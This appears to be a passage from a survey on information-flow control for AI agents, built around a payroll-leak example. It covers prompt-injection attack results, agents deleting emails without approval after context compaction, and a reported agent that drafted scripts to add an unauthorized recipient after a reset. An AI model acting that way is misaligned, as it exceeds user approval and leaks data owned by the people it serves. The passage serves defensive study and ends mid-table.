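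When the compositor rejects a set of tools, it reports which control in which policy caused the rejection, so the developers know where to start. But only the owner of the blocking policy can relax it, and that owner may have little interest in someone else's workflow. The runtime part also needs a sensitivity level for every file and table. These levels come from the sources described in the previous section and are subject to the same errors.

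The argument for accepting many rejections is that people can notice and correct a blocked task but can't undo a leak. This is a good argument if the number of mistaken rejections is moderate. If they are frequent, people will ask for broader exceptions or do the work outside the system, and the comparison should include the harm from any resulting leaks. Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting long workflows into shorter sessions, each with its own check. That reopens the original gap unless someone passes the data's sensitivity level to the next session. For example, if one session writes the payroll average to a file and a second one mails the file, C₀ for the second session has to be Confidential instead of the default, Public.

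### Rules that need more than a maximum

Some rules depend on which data an agent has read, not only on how sensitive the data was. The classic example is the Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash formalized in 1989 for firms that advise competing clients. It groups competitors into conflict-of-interest classes. A consultant may start by reading any company's data in a class, but may not then read data from that company's rivals. UK Stock Exchange requirements of this kind had the force of law.

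A session maximum cannot express this, because the files of two competing banks might both be Confidential. The record has to list the companies whose data the agent has read. If the agent keeps any memory of its work, the record also has to outlast the session. Otherwise the agent could read one bank's plans on Monday and advise its rival on Tuesday. Wei and Xiong note that research on agents has not yet fully incorporated provenance-based access control, a later development of this idea that bases decisions on an object's whole history and not just its current label.

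Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a language for rules that depend on earlier calls. Their main example is an agent that has to send the public fields of a confidential report to Alice, at most once. A rule that only Public data may leave would not be enough, because it fixes neither the recipient nor the number of attempts. The policy therefore combines several conditions:

- The email may carry only Public data.
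- Its body must be the output of a particular tool that selects approved fields. Identical text from another source does not qualify.
- The recipient must match the address that a designated directory lookup returned.
- The agent may attempt to send once, and a failed attempt counts.
- A reviewer may have to approve the exact email, and each approval works once.

A history rule can also require a step, such as a review, between reading the report and sending it. Agenra attaches sensitivity labels to individual values, but it keeps the counts, approvals and order of calls in a record for the whole task. It stores this record in a separate program written in Lean, a language that lets developers prove properties of their code. The agent can propose calls but cannot change the record. In the payroll example, an average of the salaries would inherit their Confidential label, and the first condition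 would block the email.

Counting makes policies harder to change safely. With the compositor, adding a tool can only tighten the rules, but in Agenra, broadening a permission can break a task that used to work. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, the software counts the deletion against the first permission that fits, and the agent can no longer delete B. The agent could now also delete A twice, which nobody intended.

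Shivakumar and colleagues wrote a checker that looks for such losses before a new policy takes effect. They tested it on 51 changes they had written themselves. It approved all 21 that kept every intended workflow working and none of the 30 that broke at least one. An approved change may still be insecure. For example, raising the limit on emails from one to two keeps every old workflow working but also permits a second email.

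Evidence from live agents is more limited. In one set of trials, fixed attacks made an unguarded Qwen model send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, but so did a simpler, handwritten guard. In trials with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard. The researchers ran all these trials before adding the rule about the source of the email's body. When they replayed the agents' calls, the earlier policy admitted five emails whose text came from a source other than the one the new rule requires. The new rule rejected all five, but someone had to notice it was missing before it could be added.

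These rules work only if the software processes calls in order. Otherwise, two emails submitted at the same moment could both pass a one-email limit. Shivakumar and colleagues assume that calls arrive one at a time, and Zhou and Zhang point out the same assumption in Bounded Agents, another system that tracks history and budgets.

If a rule requires that an event has never happened, no later action can satisfy the rule once the event occurs. In *APPA* (2026), only someone with named authority can then waive the rule, and the waiver covers a single call. The compositor has no such waiver, so its ban lasts until the session ends.

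### Why the record must sit outside the model

A simpler design would put the record in the agent's own context, as a note that the agent has read confidential data during the session and must not send anything outside. The agent might well follow such a note. But models accept only a limited amount of text, so the software around a long-running agent periodically replaces earlier text with a summary (compaction). The summary usually focuses on what the agent needs to finish its task, so it could leave out the note.

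In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions when it received a neutral message such as "continue". In 28 of those, the summary had left out the user's condition. Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such conditions on average.

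*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern with seven models. None broke a rule while it was visible in full, but after compaction the violation rate was 30%. On five of the models, agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary left it out and never when the summary kept it.

One remedy is to store the conditions separately and add them back after each summary. Wang and colleagues built a tool that does this and kept over 90% of the conditions. But in their email experiment, the agent still made unauthorized deletions in 13% of sessions when the condition was repeated after compaction. Restoring the text makes compliance more likely, but an enforcement point that keeps its own record can refuse the call regardless of what is in the model's context.

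These experiments tested users' instructions, not sensitivity labels, but compaction could remove a label in the same way. A summary might keep "the two engineers average $91,000" because the agent needs it for the email, but omit that the figure came from payroll. The agent would then have the figure without the label that restricts its use.

A full reset can also make an agent lose track of its task. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, cites an incident that OpenAI recorded on October 17, 2026. After a reset, one of OpenAI's internal agents pursued an unrelated malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to a message, but never ran them. One incident doesn't show how often this happens. Zava argues that a reset should count as a new session for permissions. He recommends that the surrounding software reload the task and its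 permitted actions from a record that the agent cannot edit, check whether each permission is still valid, and only then restore access to tools.

When an agent's context fills up and it continues from a summary, the session's sensitivity level should stay in force, because the summary derives from everything the agent had read. If the level reset automatically, an agent could remove a restriction by working until its context filled up. The software can safely reset the level to Public only if nothing derived from the earlier data, including saved files and notes, is still available to the agent.

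### When data returns in a later session

Many agents now have long-term memory, so sensitive data can carry over from one session to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that stores a confidential revenue forecast on the first day. On the fourth day, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes it. If the record of sensitivity starts empty in each session, each session can look harmless.

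The compositor's runtime record covers only one session. Fides, the system from Costa and colleagues, has a similar limit because it erases its labels at the end of each run, as *MemLineage* (2026) points out. Saving the final session label and restoring it next time could close this gap, but over many sessions the label would rise to the strictest one the agent had ever encountered and stay there, much like Weissman's dictionary. *AgentKernel* (2026) warns that a combined label for all of an agent's memory would make most of it unusable. Both *MemLineage* and *AgentKernel* instead label each memory entry, so a session takes on an entry's restrictions only when it retrieves that entry.

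Labels on memory entries do not help when data leaves the agent's own storage and comes back through another service. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, address this with a system for personal assistants called GAAP, which keeps three lasting records:

- A private database holds items such as a date of birth, each under a name that also serves as its label.
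- A permissions database lists which item the user allows each outside party to receive.
- A disclosure log records every item that GAAP has sent, with the recipient, the time and the details of the call.

In one GAAP example, an agent checks a user in for a flight and gives the airline a passport number. Later, the user asks it to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, even though the user didn't mention it in the new task. GAAP finds the earlier disclosure in the log, adds the passport label to whatever the airline returns, and checks whether the friend may receive the passport number. The same method works for files. If one task writes a social security number to a file, any later task that reads the file also gets the number's label.

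Without further information, GAAP has to treat a service's output as if it could contain anything the service has ever received. Short descriptions of each tool can narrow this, for example by stating that a food-ordering service returns the list of dishes but never the password. The system's security then depends partly on these descriptions, since a wrong one would remove a label that should be there. The log also misses anything the user uploads to a service without GAAP. When the service returns such data, GAAP still labels it by the call that fetched it and asks the user before sharing it, but cannot warn the user what it might contain. Stanley and colleagues also note that the log can grow without limit.

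None of the seven attacks tested against GAAP on 20 tasks succeeded. A language-model judge and a system called Conseca, which uses an isolated model to write a policy for each task, each failed against five of the seven attacks on at least some tasks. The attacks came through files, listings and text in the user's context, so the results provide little direct evidence about the disclosure log. GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than an unprotected agent did. It did about as well as that agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require more changes of plan. Across those two benchmarks, GAAP cost 2.9 times as much to run as the unprotected agent and took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28, mostly because the model has to write a plan with branches that it never uses.

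Storing earlier permissions also reduces interruptions. In a run of 100 related tasks, GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it did not store the answers. Conseca asked 0.2 per task, but it often classified disclosures as safe without asking the user.

GAAP would hold the payroll email and prompt the analyst who requested it to decide whether the supplier may receive data from the payroll table. It would do this even if the agent had saved the average in a file the week before. Asking the user is reasonable when the data is their own, such as a passport number, but the analyst has no authority to disclose salaries. To use GAAP for company data, an employer would have to set the permissions itself and prevent its staff from changing them.

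## Tracking single values and permitting release

When a system records sensitivity for the whole session, it can block even a harmless email after a single payroll lookup. Suppose the analyst's agent looks up two salaries for the head of finance and then has to email suppliers the dates the office will close for public holidays. The dates come from the company's public website, but the enforcement point blocks the email.

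To allow the holiday notice but block the average salary, software has to work out which data each message came from. The organization also needs a way to release restricted data when an authorized person agrees.

### Why a language model makes this hard

In an ordinary program, a line such as `average = (a + b) / 2` shows that the result depends only on a and b. A language model has no such line to inspect, because it computes each token from everything in its context. Any input token may therefore influence any output token, as Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF*.

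The salaries might affect the holiday notice only trivially, for example by making "Dear all" slightly more likely than "Hello". Noninterference, the strictest standard in information-flow research, prohibits even trivial effects by requiring that changing the secret changes nothing an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive for agents because it would essentially forbid any public action after the agent has read a secret, as a session-wide record already does.

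### Keeping restricted data away from the planner

The problem largely disappears if the model that chooses the tool calls never reads the restricted data. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which splits an agent into two models. A planning model has the tools but sees only the names of variables that hold untrusted data, while a quarantined model can read the contents but has no tools. The same split can also keep secrets from the planning model.

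CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea. The planner writes its plan as code, and an interpreter (a program that carries out code line by line) runs it. According to Zhou and Zhang, the interpreter tracks which values depend on which others and checks the policy at each tool call. A simplified plan for the payroll email and the holiday notice might look like this:

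| Line of the plan | Who may receive the value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `pay = read_payroll(two engineers)` | Payroll readers | Allowed |
| `avg = mean(pay)` | Payroll readers, because `avg` depends on `pay` | No check needed |
| `send_email(supplier, avg)` | | Blocked |
| `notice = read_page(holidays)` | Anyone | Allowed |
| `send_email(supplier, notice)` | | Allowed |

The interpreter blocks the average but allows the holiday notice to go out in the same session. This works as long as the initial labels are correct and every tool call goes through the interpreter.

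CaMeL limits an agent's flexibility. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, which rules out requests such as "do whatever is on my to-do list". They say that strict defences, including CaMeL and Fides, reduce the number of completed tasks on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

Fides, the system from Costa and colleagues, is more flexible because it hides a tool result only if showing it would tighten the label on the planner's context. In the payroll example, it would work like this:

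1. The agent reads the holiday page. The page is public, so the planner sees the text.
2. The agent reads the two salaries. Their label is stricter than the context's, so the software stores them in a variable and shows the planner only its name, such as `#payroll_0`.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to write a sentence with the average of `#payroll_0`. The software stores the answer in a new variable with the payroll label.
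4. The planner calls the email tool with that variable as the message. The software fills in the text, compares its label with the recipient, and blocks the email to the supplier. It would allow the same email to the head of finance.
5. The planner sends the holiday notice. Its context has never contained the salaries, so the software allows this.

Step 4 blocks the leak only if the policy compares readers on every call. Microsoft's more lenient sample policy would allow the email if nothing untrusted had influenced it.

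The planner can also open a variable, but its context then takes on the payroll label and the holiday notice is blocked again. In some tasks the planner must open a variable because the next step depends on the variable's contents. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks in this group, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

They tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

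| Environment | No defence | Labels and checks, nothing hidden | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovers some of the task completions lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policy already allowed most of the necessary calls and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over a planner with checks alone grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

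Of the attacks tested, 152 succeeded against the undefended agent, 21 against Fides with its checks switched off, and none with the checks on. None succeeded with the checks on because the policy forbids the calls that the attacks need. The measurement is less informative now, because *APPA*, which describes a newer system, reports that frontier models resist AgentDojo's standard injections without any defence. The tests also hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was secret, so they don't show how well agents work when the hidden variables contain something like payroll data.

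Hiding data from the planner does not protect the quarantined model. An email could instruct that model to write an empty summary, which Fides would then deliver to the right person.

### What a yes or no can reveal

Suppose the agent is instructed to send the supplier the holiday notice only if one of the engineers earns more than $90,000. The quarantined model checks the salaries and returns "yes". The planner reads this and sends the notice. The email contains only public information, but a supplier who knows the rule can infer from receiving it that an engineer earns more than $90,000.

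This is an implicit flow: information passes through the agent's choice of action instead of the content of a message. Fides does not prevent it. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference, which covers data that moves directly into an output but not what an observer can infer from the order or choice of tool calls. They consider this a practical compromise and note that TaintDroid, an older system that tracked private data on Android phones, made the same one.

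One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but seventeen can identify any whole-dollar salary up to $131,071, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. An honest agent would rarely ask that many questions, but an attacker who could make it repeat the question might.

Fides lets a policy take the size of an answer into account. A label can include the type of the value, and the types have an order:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

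A company could let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text influence an action, since one bit is too small to contain an instruction, but forbid this for free text. For secrets, the company should also limit the number of answers, because k yes-or-no answers reveal at most k bits if nothing else gets out.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

Other researchers let the model read everything and then estimate which inputs influenced the output. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed an early version, permissive label propagation, in 2024. Their method looks for a subset of the inputs that produces a similar answer, then generates the answer again from only that subset. The new answer needs only the subset's labels. This is sound because the model never sees the other inputs when it writes the final version, but it is slow. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *RTBAS* that even the optimized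 version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls with four to six sensitivity levels.

RTBAS replaces the search with a screener that picks out the relevant parts of the history in a single pass. The software masks everything else before the model writes its next response or tool call, and asks the user to confirm any call that would still break the policy. For the holiday notice, the screener should keep the web page and mask the salaries. There are two kinds of screener:

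- A second language model reads the history and judges which parts the next step needs.
- A small neural network makes the same judgment from attention scores, which estimate how much each input token contributed to an output token. A small open model can compute these scores even if the agent runs on a closed one.

Zhong and colleagues compared 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls. The scores were below 0.2 for 74% to 86% of the pairs in which the call did not depend on the input. But they were also below 0.2 for some of the pairs in which it did: 14% for an agent running on GPT-4o and 44% for one running on Claude. A cutoff at 0.2 would therefore miss many real dependencies.

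Masking makes such mistakes less dangerous. If the screener masks the salaries when the agent needs them, the agent may fail or invent a figure, but it cannot copy the real ones. If the screener wrongly leaves them unmasked, the label stays strict and the user gets an unnecessary question. An implicit flow remains possible because the choice of what to mask can depend on the masked text.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke the policy, and task completion under attack fell by less than 2%. In a separate test of accidental leaks, the calls it ran without confirmation matched those of an ideal system in all but one task. Its completion figures are much better than those for Fides, though the two papers used different policies and people could step in at different points.

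#### Geometric Information Flow

Štorek and colleagues try to put the estimate on a mathematical footing. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their method, Geometric Information Flow (GIF), considers tiny random changes to the embeddings of one stretch of input, such as the two salaries, and measures how far they shift the model's probabilities for a chosen output token, such as the "91" in "$91,000". If U is the random change and Y is the output token, the flow is the mutual information I(U; Y), which measures how much Y reveals about U. Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so GIF uses the formula

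GIF = ½ log det(I + τM)

Here τ is the variance of the random changes, I is the identity matrix, and M is a matrix that records how strongly each possible direction of change moves the output probabilities. Štorek and colleagues prove that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. They checked the proof in Lean.

The guarantee covers only tiny changes around one prompt, so it does not cover a difference as large as that between salaries of $88,000 and $120,000. It also limits how much GIF can underestimate a flow, but not how much flow is acceptable. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's own criteria and 16 to the remaining text. The ranking is useful, but even the harmless text scores well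 above zero, so someone has to set a threshold or a second model has to make the final decision.

In tests on three benchmarks, GIF found nearly all the policy violations without a second model. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, matched or beat GPT-5.5 as a judge at about one eighty-first of the cost when GIF pointed it to the most influential parts of the input. Scores computed on small models also held for models up to 200 times larger, so an organization could use GIF with a commercial model whose internals it cannot access. The proof does not cover that use, because it applies only to the model that GIF measures.

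#### Auditing after the fact

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines the log of a finished run, so it can find a leak but not stop one. It looks for a link between each source, such as a web page, and each later sensitive action:

1. It checks whether a unique marker that it added to the source appears in the action's arguments.
2. It looks for overlapping text.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts, first as a whole and then in pieces.
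4. If none of these finds a link, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained only something neutral, such as "No relevant information found."

The last step is the most interesting for the payroll email, because "$91,000" appears nowhere in the payroll table. A good judge should detect that the agent could not have written that figure without the salaries. The same question can expose implicit flows, where nothing from the source appears in the action.

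The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which involved a real flow. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the flows it missed had been paraphrased repeatedly. The audit took about a quarter of a second per step examined.

Fides found only 108 of the flows and raised 106 false alarms, but this comparison isn't entirely fair. The researchers used Fides as a detector that treats any path from a source to a sensitive action as a leak, although it is meant to restrict actions in advance. Also, 40 of its 92 misses came from four agent toolkits in which it flagged nothing, which may indicate a setup problem.

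An after-the-fact audit is still useful alongside a blocking system because it can show an administrator which labels are missing. Organizations should be more cautious about using any of these estimates to decide whether a salary may be sent outside the organization.

### Tracking derivations inside a database

A database records exactly which rows go into a result, so an average the database calculates is much easier to track than one a language model writes. DAPLab uses this in a system called Data Flow Control. Each rule specifies a source table, a destination if there is one, a condition the result has to meet, and what happens if it doesn't, such as removing the offending rows or cancelling the whole query.

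A payroll rule might require every released average to cover at least ten employees. Suppose the agent asks for the average pay of engineers:

`SELECT AVG(salary) FROM payroll WHERE job = 'engineer'`

The software rewrites the query before the database runs it. In simplified form, the new version is

`SELECT AVG(salary) FROM payroll WHERE job = 'engineer' HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT employee_id) >= 10`

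With two engineers, the query returns nothing. With two hundred, it returns the average. No model has to judge whether the result is safe.

Rules can also require that a value be derived from a particular source. In DAPLab's tax example, the agent may add an expense only if the query reads it from an actual receipt. An invented expense fails even if its values happen to match a real receipt.

The rewriting barely slows queries. On a standard database benchmark, a query that took 100 milliseconds took 100.11 milliseconds with a rule in force. By comparison, recording the full origin of every row can make a query 100 to 1,000 times slower. Because the rewriting happens outside the database, it works with common products such as PostgreSQL and Snowflake. DAPLab's benchmark measured speed but not whether agents complete their tasks.

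The protection ends when the result leaves the database. If the agent reads the two salaries for a legitimate internal purpose and calculates the average itself, Data Flow Control does not check the email that follows. It also does not yet track data that an agent writes to an intermediate table and uses in a later step. DAPLab plans to cover both cases. In the meantime, an organization could combine Data Flow Control with labels. A result that passes the ten-person rule would get a label that lets anyone receive it, and everything else from the table would keep the payroll label.

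### Release rules

Relaxing a confidentiality label is called declassification. A declassification rule, such as the ten-person average, states in advance what may be released, in what form and to whom. *APPA* calls the code that carries out such a rule a sanitizer. An administrator registers the sanitizer with the label it accepts and the label it may give to its output. A payroll sanitizer might accept data that only payroll readers may see, average it over at least ten people, and output a figure that suppliers may receive.

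The calculation has to run in ordinary code. If a language model outputs a figure labeled as the average of 200 salaries, the software cannot verify whether it is the average or one person's pay.

Even a well-enforced minimum can fail when there are several releases. Suppose ten engineers earn $91,000 on average, and after a new hire the average over eleven is $92,000. Both averages satisfy the rule, but together they reveal the new engineer's exact pay:

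11 × 92,000 − 10 × 91,000 = $102,000

To prevent this, the software would need a record of earlier releases, or the organization could publish averages on fixed dates and round them.

### Endorsement, approval and fatigue

Endorsement, the counterpart of declassification for trust, allows data from an untrusted source to influence actions that normally require trusted data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten tasks, each needing a protected tool. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and a person has to approve each of the ten calls. If the person reads the email first and endorses it, that one decision replaces the ten approvals.

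Asking for fewer approvals is risky because the person has to notice any malicious line in the email. Approving ten calls one at a time gives ten chances to catch a problem, though people may check each one less carefully.

Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out the equivalent for secrets. Whether private information should be released depends on the recipient and the purpose, so they prefer having a person approve each message to removing the restriction from the data. This seems right for the payroll average. The head of finance might agree to send it to one supplier during a contract negotiation without wanting the agent to use it freely for the rest of the day.

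Frequent confirmation requests lead to approval fatigue. OpenAI's custom GPTs required users to confirm every tool call, according to Zhong and colleagues, and GitHub Copilot Chat requires confirmation for every call that does more than read. A system that can show that most calls comply with the policy can request confirmation only for the rest.

Approvals also need protection from the agent. In Kolluri and colleagues' system, the label-tracking software triggers the approval request, so text that manipulates the model cannot suppress it. An attacker could still try to influence what the approver sees. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work, but suggest that it show the labels and the origin of the data. For the payroll email, a useful screen would show the exact sentence, the supplier's address and that the figure came from two rows of the payroll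 table.

### Planners that look for a permitted route

An agent can complete many blocked tasks in another way. The analyst's agent could answer the supplier with a company-wide average, use a published salary survey, or ask the head of finance for approval. An agent given the policy can look for such alternatives before it is blocked.

Kolluri and colleagues designed Prudentia to do this on top of Fides. Its planner receives the policy for each tool and the current label on its own context. Before opening a hidden variable, the planner must state why it needs to open it and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can then request endorsement, or open the variable without endorsement if none of the later calls needs a trusted context. The underlying enforcement does not change, so a poor plan may require more time or approvals but cannot break the policy.

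They also proposed a different way to measure such systems. Earlier papers compared a secure agent that gets no human help with an unprotected agent that can do anything. In practice, a company would require a person to approve the unprotected agent's important actions. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with o3-mini when every system had to ask for approval of any action it could not show was safe.

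| System | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels; a person approves every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for Fides, although it completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% compared with 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Prudentia stopped every attack without needing any approvals. The WASP tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading anything untrusted. No people took part in these tests. The researchers assumed that a person would approve the calls in successful runs and stop harmful ones, so the tests measured how often the systems would ask for approval but not how well people would decide.

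The APPA system goes further and tells the agent which routes are open after a block. It considers four:

- The agent can first complete a step that the policy requires, such as a review.
- Someone with authority can approve this one call.
- A registered sanitizer can turn the data into a form that the recipient may receive.
- The agent can do the sensitive reading in a child branch, a temporary copy of its context that the software discards afterwards.

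Since reading more data can only tighten a label, the software searches these registered routes instead of letting the model try again and again.

The child branch solves the holiday problem differently from Fides. The agent opens a branch, reads the salaries there and writes the summary for the head of finance. The branch starts with the parent's label and takes on the payroll restriction, but the parent's context never contains the salaries. If the software then discards the branch, the parent can still email the holiday notice. Any external action the branch has already taken, such as sending a message, stays on record.

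A branch can also return a result in a form that the parent fixed in advance, such as a number within a certain range. This keeps instructions out of the parent's context, but an attacker who controls the branch could still choose a false number, and the number could still be confidential, such as a salary. The average would keep the payroll label unless the organization had registered a rule to relax it.

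APPA also checks the label that a call would produce, not just the current one. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. In one example, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address. If the software checked only the current label, it would detect the problem after the email had been sent.

The researchers tested APPA with three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated company workflows, APPA completed 88% to 90% of the runs, and none of the attacks in 600 runs succeeded. Comparable agents without enforcement completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of the attacks on them succeeded. Enforcement therefore lowered completion by only a few points. Completion depended mostly on the alternative routes. Without the suggestions after a block, completion with Luna fell from 88% to 35%, and without child branches to 56.5%.

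Two versions of Fides completed fewer than half of the Bench-Corp runs and let through about a third of the attacks. The researchers had configured them without several rules that the workflows require, such as exact recipients, so these results are weak evidence about Fides's design. On a second benchmark, APPA also stopped every attack, but it did worse on tasks that use the agent's memory, completing 71 of 150 runs under ordinary instructions. One of the Fides versions completed all 150 because it left the memory unguarded. For the same reason, it let through 103 of 150 attacks when the researchers encouraged the agents to follow instructions in the data.

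### Who may release data

Kolluri and colleagues treat the user as trusted and let the user approve exceptions. Trusting the user this way is reasonable when the danger is an attacker's hidden instruction, but in the payroll example it has the same weakness as GAAP's prompts, because the analyst could approve disclosing salaries without having the authority to do so.

In a role-based scheme, release can be a permission of its own, attached to the role that is responsible for the data. In the notation used earlier,

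(release payroll, Head of Finance) ∈ PA

The company in the example might divide the authority like this:

| Decision | Who holds the authority |
|---|---|
| Read payroll for a task | Payroll Analyst or Head of Finance, and the agent on their behalf |
| Release an average over ten or more people | The software, under a rule that the Head of Finance approved |
| Release individual pay or a smaller average | Head of Finance, for one message at a time |
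| Change the ten-person rule | Head of Finance and a second approver, such as a data protection officer |

The agent's role has no release permissions, even when the head of finance is using the agent. Otherwise a hidden instruction could make the agent approve its own email. If a report draws on data from both HR and Finance, each department has to release its own part, as in Myers and Liskov's labels.

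The software also has to check where an approval comes from. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The format leaves no room for a malicious instruction, but a "yes" from the wrong source would still send out confidential data. They distinguish evidence from authority. A company directory can supply the supplier's correct email address, but it cannot approve sending the supplier anything. A claim in the supplier's email that the head of finance has agreed is not an approval either.

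APPA enforces this with a mandate for each approver, which lists the recipients and exceptions that the approver may allow. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. A model may make mistakes, but it cannot approve anything outside its mandate, so a company could let a model approve routine messages between colleagues and reserve payroll approvals for the head of finance. Each approval applies to the exact text and recipient of one call and leaves the label on the data unchanged. If the head of finance approves the email about the two engineers and the supplier writes back to ask about a third, the agent needs a new approval.

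## Keeping restrictions in force across agents and services

In the payroll example, one agent reads the salaries and sends the email, so a single program can record the lookup and check the email. Other companies split such work between several agents. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that puts the data into a budget report, and a sales agent that sends the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary for the agent that takes it. The sales agent may have no access to payroll, and its log contains no payroll lookup. A check on its email therefore needs information about what the accounting agent read.

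### Where the enforcement point has to stand

The enforcement point has to act after the model has chosen an action and before the action takes effect. If it acts earlier, the text or the recipient may still change. Like the session record, it has to be separate from the model.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) routes every tool call through a program called a gateway. The gateway logs each permitted call before it runs, and refuses the call if it cannot reach the log. On an idle machine, 99% of decisions took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, not counting the model or the network.

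A gateway controls only the calls that go through it. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to contact the mail server directly, and Chen and colleagues exclude such actions from their guarantee. An organization has to block such routes itself, for example by giving its service passwords to the gateway and not to the agents.

### How OpenAgentFlow checks an action

Agents act in different ways. One calls a payroll service directly, while another taps through a mail app on a phone. OpenAgentFlow converts every proposed action into a common format called an AgentEvent, which has nine fields:

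e = ⟨s, a, c, τ, o, p, π, m, t⟩

| Field | Meaning | For the sales agent's email |
|---|---|---|
| s | Session | The budget-report task |
| a | Agent | The sales agent |
| c | Channel | A mail tool |
| τ | Type of action | A tool call |
| o | Target | The tool's "send" function |
| p | Payload | The message and the report |
| π | Provenance | Where the software observed the data earlier |
| m | Other context | The policies for this session |
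| t | Time | When the agent proposed the email |

One rule can then cover a report sent through a mail tool and one typed into a phone app. To add another channel, a developer writes code that intercepts its actions and converts them.

All the agents in a session share one memory, which the software keeps outside them. When a monitored tool returns a sensitive value, the software records the value, its kind and its source. It does not rely on what agents claim about where data came from. Each proposed action then goes through up to four stages:

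1. T1 applies explicit rules about tools, targets and high-impact actions such as payments. It can allow or refuse the action, or demand a review.
2. T2 searches the payload for sensitive patterns and for values recorded earlier in the session. If a value from a protected source is on its way to a forbidden destination, T2 refuses the action or removes the value.
3. T3 judges the meaning of actions that the first two stages left open. A small language model can do this.
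4. T4, a larger model, decides the remaining cases and any that T1 marked for review.

In the three-agent example, the accounting agent's lookup succeeds, and the software records the salaries. If the finance agent copies them into the report, T2 finds the same figures in the sales agent's email and can block it.

### What the OpenAgentFlow tests measured

Chen and colleagues first tested the system on 300 cases they had written, 172 of which it should block and 128 of which it should allow. It decided 94% correctly, blocking 164 of the 172 and wrongly blocking 10 of the 128. Most of the leaks copied a value, usually a phone number or email address, from one app or tool into another, and the system stopped all 158 of these. All its mistakes were on 20 hard cases, where it missed eight of ten disguised values and blocked all ten harmless values that looked sensitive, such as order numbers.

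A comparison with AgentSpec, an existing rule-based monitor, suggests that the session history accounts for most of this success. AgentSpec got 279 cases right when it received the history, three fewer than OpenAgentFlow. When it received only the current action, it got 128 right, the same as a system that allows everything.

The second test used 1,220 proposed tool calls from recorded AgentDojo runs, of which 868 were safe and 352 unsafe. For each call, the system received the user's request and the history so far. Its accuracy was 97.62%, compared with 71.15% for allowing everything. It stopped 96.59% of the unsafe calls and interfered with 1.96% of the safe ones. When the T4 model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged every call without the earlier stages, it caught slightly more unsafe calls (98.58%) but interfered with 11.41% of the safe ones. The earlier stages helped by settling 718 calls, nearly all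 of them safe, before they reached T4. The main result uses the most accurate of several T4 models compared on these same calls, so accuracy on new data may be somewhat lower.

This second result is weak evidence about data passing between agents, because each case had its own session and the test mainly covered the checks of meaning, not the matching of recorded values.

### When a value is averaged or reworded

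The matching in T2 makes OpenAgentFlow partly a sensitive-data detector with a memory. It can recognize a salary that an ordinary detector would ignore, provided that the payroll tool's monitor marks salaries as sensitive. But the salary has to appear in the message. Suppose the software has recorded $88,000 and $94,000. From the published matching rules, the first two stages would probably treat messages to the supplier like this:

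| Message | Match with a recorded salary | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| "One engineer earns $88,000" | Yes | Blocked |
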